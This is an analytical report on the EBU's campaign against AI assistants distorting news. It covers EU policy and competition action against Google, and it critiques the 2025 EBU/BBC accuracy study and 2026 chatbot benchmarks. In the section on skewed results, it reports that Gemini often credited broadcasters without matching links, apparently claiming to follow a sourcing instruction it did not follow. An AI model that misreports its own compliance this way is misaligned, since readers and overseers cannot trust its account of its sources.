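Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, protects recognised media outlets when very large platforms take down their posts or make them harder to find. It does not address AI assistants that garble news articles. The EBU runs a separate campaign on Article 18, called "Trusted Media = protected posts". In *Big Tech needs a little help respecting the European Media Freedom Act*, Burnley (2025), the EBU's legal and policy director, criticised X, Apple's App Store and Google Play for doing little to comply. Burnley also complained of cumbersome procedures,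 such as having to email a Word document to claim protection, though Meta's forms were easier to use.

The EBU has more leverage in that campaign. Burnley described compliance as "a legal requirement, not just a suggestion" and warned that the Commission and national regulators would take over if the platforms did not improve. Facts In : Facts Out has no equivalent rule on accuracy to cite, which may help explain why its organisers invited the companies to collaborate.

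### The competition inquiry into Google

Renate Nicolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission's digital policy department, spoke at the EBU's forum in March 2026. But the Commission's most visible effort on AI and news has been in competition law. In December 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether Google uses publishers' content for its AI search features without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search results.

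The inquiry was still open in autumn 2026. The Commission had sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the answers could decide whether the opt-out was enough. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishers' groups then submitted evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue, which is a far stronger incentive than any the campaign can offer.

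A decision against Google could give publishers much of what the campaign wants on consent and fair recognition, but it would not require Google to correct any answers. The Commission could close the case once Google improved its opt-out and payments, even if its summaries were no more reliable.

Publishers have also pursued these aims through other groups. SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news, gained more than 40 members in October 2026, including The New York Times, AFP and The Economist (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Unlike the campaign, SPUR has well-known news organisations as public, individual members. It is also writing standards without waiting for AI companies to agree to talks.

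Later that month, seven publishers' groups asked the EU and Canada to act on AI search summaries at their summit in Montreal. *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups wanted the leaders to commit to monitoring how AI systems use news, and that SPUR's technical standard for tracking this use had won support. Data on this use could help publishers check whether companies respect their refusals, which is hard to do now.

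In November 2026, Germany and ten other EU countries called for new copyright rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Their call goes further than the EBU's request to enforce existing laws. Like that request, it concerns the use of content rather than the accuracy of AI answers.

### Prominence and the UN event

The EBU's lobbying in 2026 has focused partly on making public service media easier to find. On 9 June its director general, Noel Curran, spoke in Brussels about the coming revision of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's main law on television and video services. In *It's time to get prominence right*, Curran (2026) called the revision perhaps the best opportunity in years to help people find trustworthy content of general interest. If the new rules covered AI assistants, they could make Gemini cite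 public broadcasters more often, but they would not make its quotations accurate.

The EBU took a similar request to the United Nations in July 2026, at a side event of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its partners were the 5Rights Foundation, Fondation Abeona and the Global Trust Challenge. The four groups made three formal requests. The EBU asked for "trust anchor" status, 5Rights made a demand about systems that affect children, and Abeona and the Global Trust Challenge asked for open technical standards, which innovators and public officials would develop together so that technology companies could not dictate them alone.

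The EBU's call for enforceable accountability on news accuracy was not among the three requests. Advanced Television's report mentions no speaker from an AI company. Keita Azuma, a policy researcher at the UN's university and training institute, argued at the event for more AI literacy and for societies better able to cope with unreliable information. That approach would leave much of the work of catching errors to readers.

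## How well the evidence supports the campaign

The campaign relies mainly on the 2025 study, which is good evidence that AI assistants often handled the news badly in mid-2025. It does not show that nearly half of the assistants' answers were false. The most common serious fault was poor sourcing, and Gemini accounted for more than half of those cases. Newer assistants did well in a 2026 test of specific facts, but they were much less reliable when a question contained a mistake.

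### How the study worked

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" A team of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers. They also rated 353 answers to questions that individual broadcasters had added, but the main results don't include these.

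The journalists rated each answer on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialisation, which means adding a value judgement that is not in the cited source. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one criterion, and the share rises to 81% when minor faults are included.

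The table shows the share of answers with a significant issue. The quotation column covers only answers that contained a direct quotation.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | General accuracy | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
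| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |
| All except Gemini | 34% | 18% | 18% | 9% | 14% |

The last row and the general accuracy column are calculated from figures that the EBU and BBC published. Their own accuracy figure of 20% combines general accuracy with the accuracy of quotations.

The assistants struggled most with complicated or fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But the assistants also got some easy questions wrong. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was still pope, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

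### Gemini's answer about Elon Musk

Gemini's answer to Radio France about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute had faults on four of the five criteria. It relied on a satirical radio programme, linked to an unrelated Telegraph video, and cited a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed a key claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled Le Monde article, so most readers could not have found out who first made the claim.

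Gemini also failed to separate opinion from fact, because it did not make clear who believed the gesture was meant to appeal to white supremacists. It changed the tense of the joke it quoted and added "non, non". Radio France's evaluator wrote that the answer had "zero context, nothing".

The altered wording hardly matters, but using a comedy programme as evidence could mislead anyone who did not recognise its name. The headline figure counts this answer once, the same as a fully correct answer with no links, because the study treated a complete lack of links as a significant sourcing issue.

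### How far Gemini drives the totals

That rule matters because 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Across the four assistants, 848 answers had a significant sourcing issue, and 483 of them came from Gemini. Without Gemini, 365 of 2,034 answers had such an issue, so the rate falls from 31% to about 18%. The rate for significant issues of any kind falls from 45% to about 34%.

The accuracy results hardly depend on Gemini. When quotations are included, each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of its answers. On general accuracy alone, Gemini had the fewest significant issues. Gemini's users were no more likely than users of the other assistants to get a misleading answer, but they often had no way to check the answer they got.

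The 20% figure is more relevant than the 45% to a campaign named after facts. It is still serious, since about one answer in five could materially mislead a reader. On their page about the study, the EBU and BBC say that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". Of the answers that used a broadcaster's work as a source, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy. This is the closest measure of the claim, and it is high enough to worry a broadcaster, though only a third of the headline 45%.

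### What could have skewed the results

Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Few ordinary users would write this, and it probably made Gemini's sourcing look worse. Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of its answers, often crediting the broadcaster without a matching link. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4%. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was claiming to follow the instruction without actually doing so. But the instruction may have made the assistants more accurate by directing them to good reporting. The journalists did not mark an assistant down for using other sources.

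Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites, but they lifted these blocks for the test. This better access probably improved the assistants' answers, though it also gave them more material that they could misquote. In this respect the test was close to what the campaign wants, because the broadcasters had agreed to the use of their content. The assistants still made many errors, so consent alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

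There is a little evidence on what happens when publishers refuse to let AI companies use their content. Radio-Canada calculated that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were Wikipedia pages. Its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The EBU and BBC think the lawsuit may explain the heavy use of Wikipedia, but they do not know.

The journalists were also rating the use of their own employers' work. They knew that work well enough to notice subtle distortions, but they had a reason to be strict. The organisers took several precautions. As DW (2025) reported, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. They received written and video briefings with examples of significant and lesser faults. Each broadcaster's project team checked the evidence for every significant issue, and a central team reviewed the data.

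These precautions would have prevented bias against a particular company, but not against AI in general. Most of the people checking the ratings worked for the same broadcasters, and the EBU and BBC published no figure for how often two journalists agreed when rating the same answer. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a test covering 15 countries, one group of experts wrote the reference texts and a different group scored the chatbots. A similar separation would have made the broadcasters' results more convincing.

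The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Differences in how strictly broadcasters rated answers may help explain it, and assistants may also work less well in some languages. The EBU and BBC warn against using the study to rank countries.

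The choice of questions probably made the test easier. The organisers were not trying to trick the assistants and did not consider difficulty when choosing questions. They preferred subjects that many broadcasters had covered, so good sources were available. They also had to choose early, which left fewer stories still developing. However, the test used free versions of the assistants, and people who pay may get better answers.

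The study probably overstates the sourcing problems that an ordinary Gemini user would have met. Whether it overstates or understates accuracy problems is less clear, because easy questions and good access may have offset strict marking. The study did not compare AI systems with other ways of getting news, such as a search engine or a newspaper. It also did not test whether AI companies had permission to use articles or paid for them, so it provides little evidence on two of the campaign's five principles.

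### Improvement between the BBC's two rounds

Only the BBC rated answers in both its first study and the international one. The share it found to have a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 about six months later, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% |
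| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The improvement in accuracy was smaller and could be due to chance. It came mainly from Gemini, whose rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. ChatGPT used the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds. Gemini's sourcing stayed about as poor as before, with significant issues in 47% of its answers to the BBC.

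The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, so the real improvement may have been larger than the measured one. But fewer of the second round's questions were about developing stories, which would have made them easier to answer.

Companies have since replaced the models that the broadcasters tested. OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, before the study came out. Gemini still used the tested model, 2.5 Flash, then, but Google has since released newer ones. The 45% figure is therefore a finding about mid-2025, and quoting it as a current error rate is a misuse.

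No one is known to have repeated the study. Doing so would require a lot of labor, since checking a single answer could take hours, according to the journalists. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that their method needs further work before they can use it regularly and on a larger scale.

### Tests in 2026

The most encouraging later evidence comes from a test led by Stanford University. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions from 9 to 22 February 2026. The questions were based on BBC News articles that were typically less than a day old and came from six of the BBC's regional services, each in a different language. Every question was about a specific detail, such as a figure or a place, and had five possible answers.

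Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. Gemini's high scores are consistent with the 2025 study, in which it also did relatively well on general accuracy. They do not show that Google has fixed Gemini's sourcing, because a chatbot could score a point without citing anything.

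Multiple choice makes a test easier. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%. The chatbots also did much worse when a question contained a subtle false premise, as it might if a user misremembered a story. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on questions without false premises fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. The broadcasters' 2025 questions did not include false premises of this kind.

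Suzgun and colleagues also found that over 70% of errors arose because a chatbot retrieved the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it retrieved the right article, it almost always picked the correct answer. This complicates the campaign's slogan, because in this test facts that went in usually came out. But picking a figure from a list is much easier than summarising an article fairly or quoting it exactly, which were among the tasks the broadcasters judged.

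The results give some support to the campaign's call for plurality. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details. The researchers expect worse results for less prominent publishers, whose articles are harder to find online than the BBC's.

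A second test produced much worse results, partly because it was harder. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 3,135 questions from Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About half came from real online discussions. Experts and AI systems wrote the rest, including some meant to expose weaknesses. Experts in journalism, policy and intelligence set the standards, and AI judges applied them to answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

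Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This figure is not comparable to the 20% in the broadcasters' 2025 study, which counted only inaccuracies that could materially mislead and covered many subjects besides elections.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a higher figure, a 90% chance that an answer about the US midterm elections is flawed. The flaws it counts include a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Forum AI classes Al Jazeera as such an outlet, so an accurate answer that cited it could fail. Like the broadcasters' 45%, the figure combines very different kinds of faults.

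Unlike the EBU and BBC, Wilde and colleagues published figures for agreement between raters. Their experts had detailed guidelines but still disagreed on some judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.83 when classifying types of source and 0.69 when deciding whether an outlet was state-controlled.

Neither test included Copilot or Perplexity, and neither measured how often a chatbot misrepresents the publisher it cites. There is therefore no good evidence on whether such misrepresentation, the campaign's main concern, has become rarer since 2025.

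### How many people get news this way

AI assistants are still mostly a supplement to other news sources, although the EBU said in its October 2025 press release that they were "already replacing search engines for many users". One person in ten uses a chatbot for news each week, but only 1% call AI their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Seventeen percent of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use did not grow over the year in the United States, the UK, France or Germany, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

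A separate survey does show steady growth in the use of AI for news. Across six countries, 9% of people used it this way, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024 (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Many more people come across AI answers without looking for them. In the same research, 57% had seen or used an AI-generated search answer in the previous week.

The 2025 study cannot show how reliable those search answers are. The EBU and BBC considered testing Google's AI Overviews but left them out because Google often did not show them for news questions. Google still leaves them out of most searches for hard news.

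The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of all respondents trusted news from chatbots, compared with 44% of chatbot users. Simon's figure is 72% among people who had used AI for news in the previous week, a narrower group. But more people said they used AI because they wanted a faster and easier answer (64%) than because it was more reliable than other sources (21%). Warning people about errors may therefore do little to change their habits.

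Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, though only 9% used chatbots for news. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they click through. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people consistently clicked through from AI search answers and 28% rarely or never did. Among people who click through from chatbots, 51% want more detail. They are also more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to be checking the news or its source. Readers who check this way would notice a link to the wrong newspaper, but few would spend the hours that journalists sometimes needed to check a whole answer.
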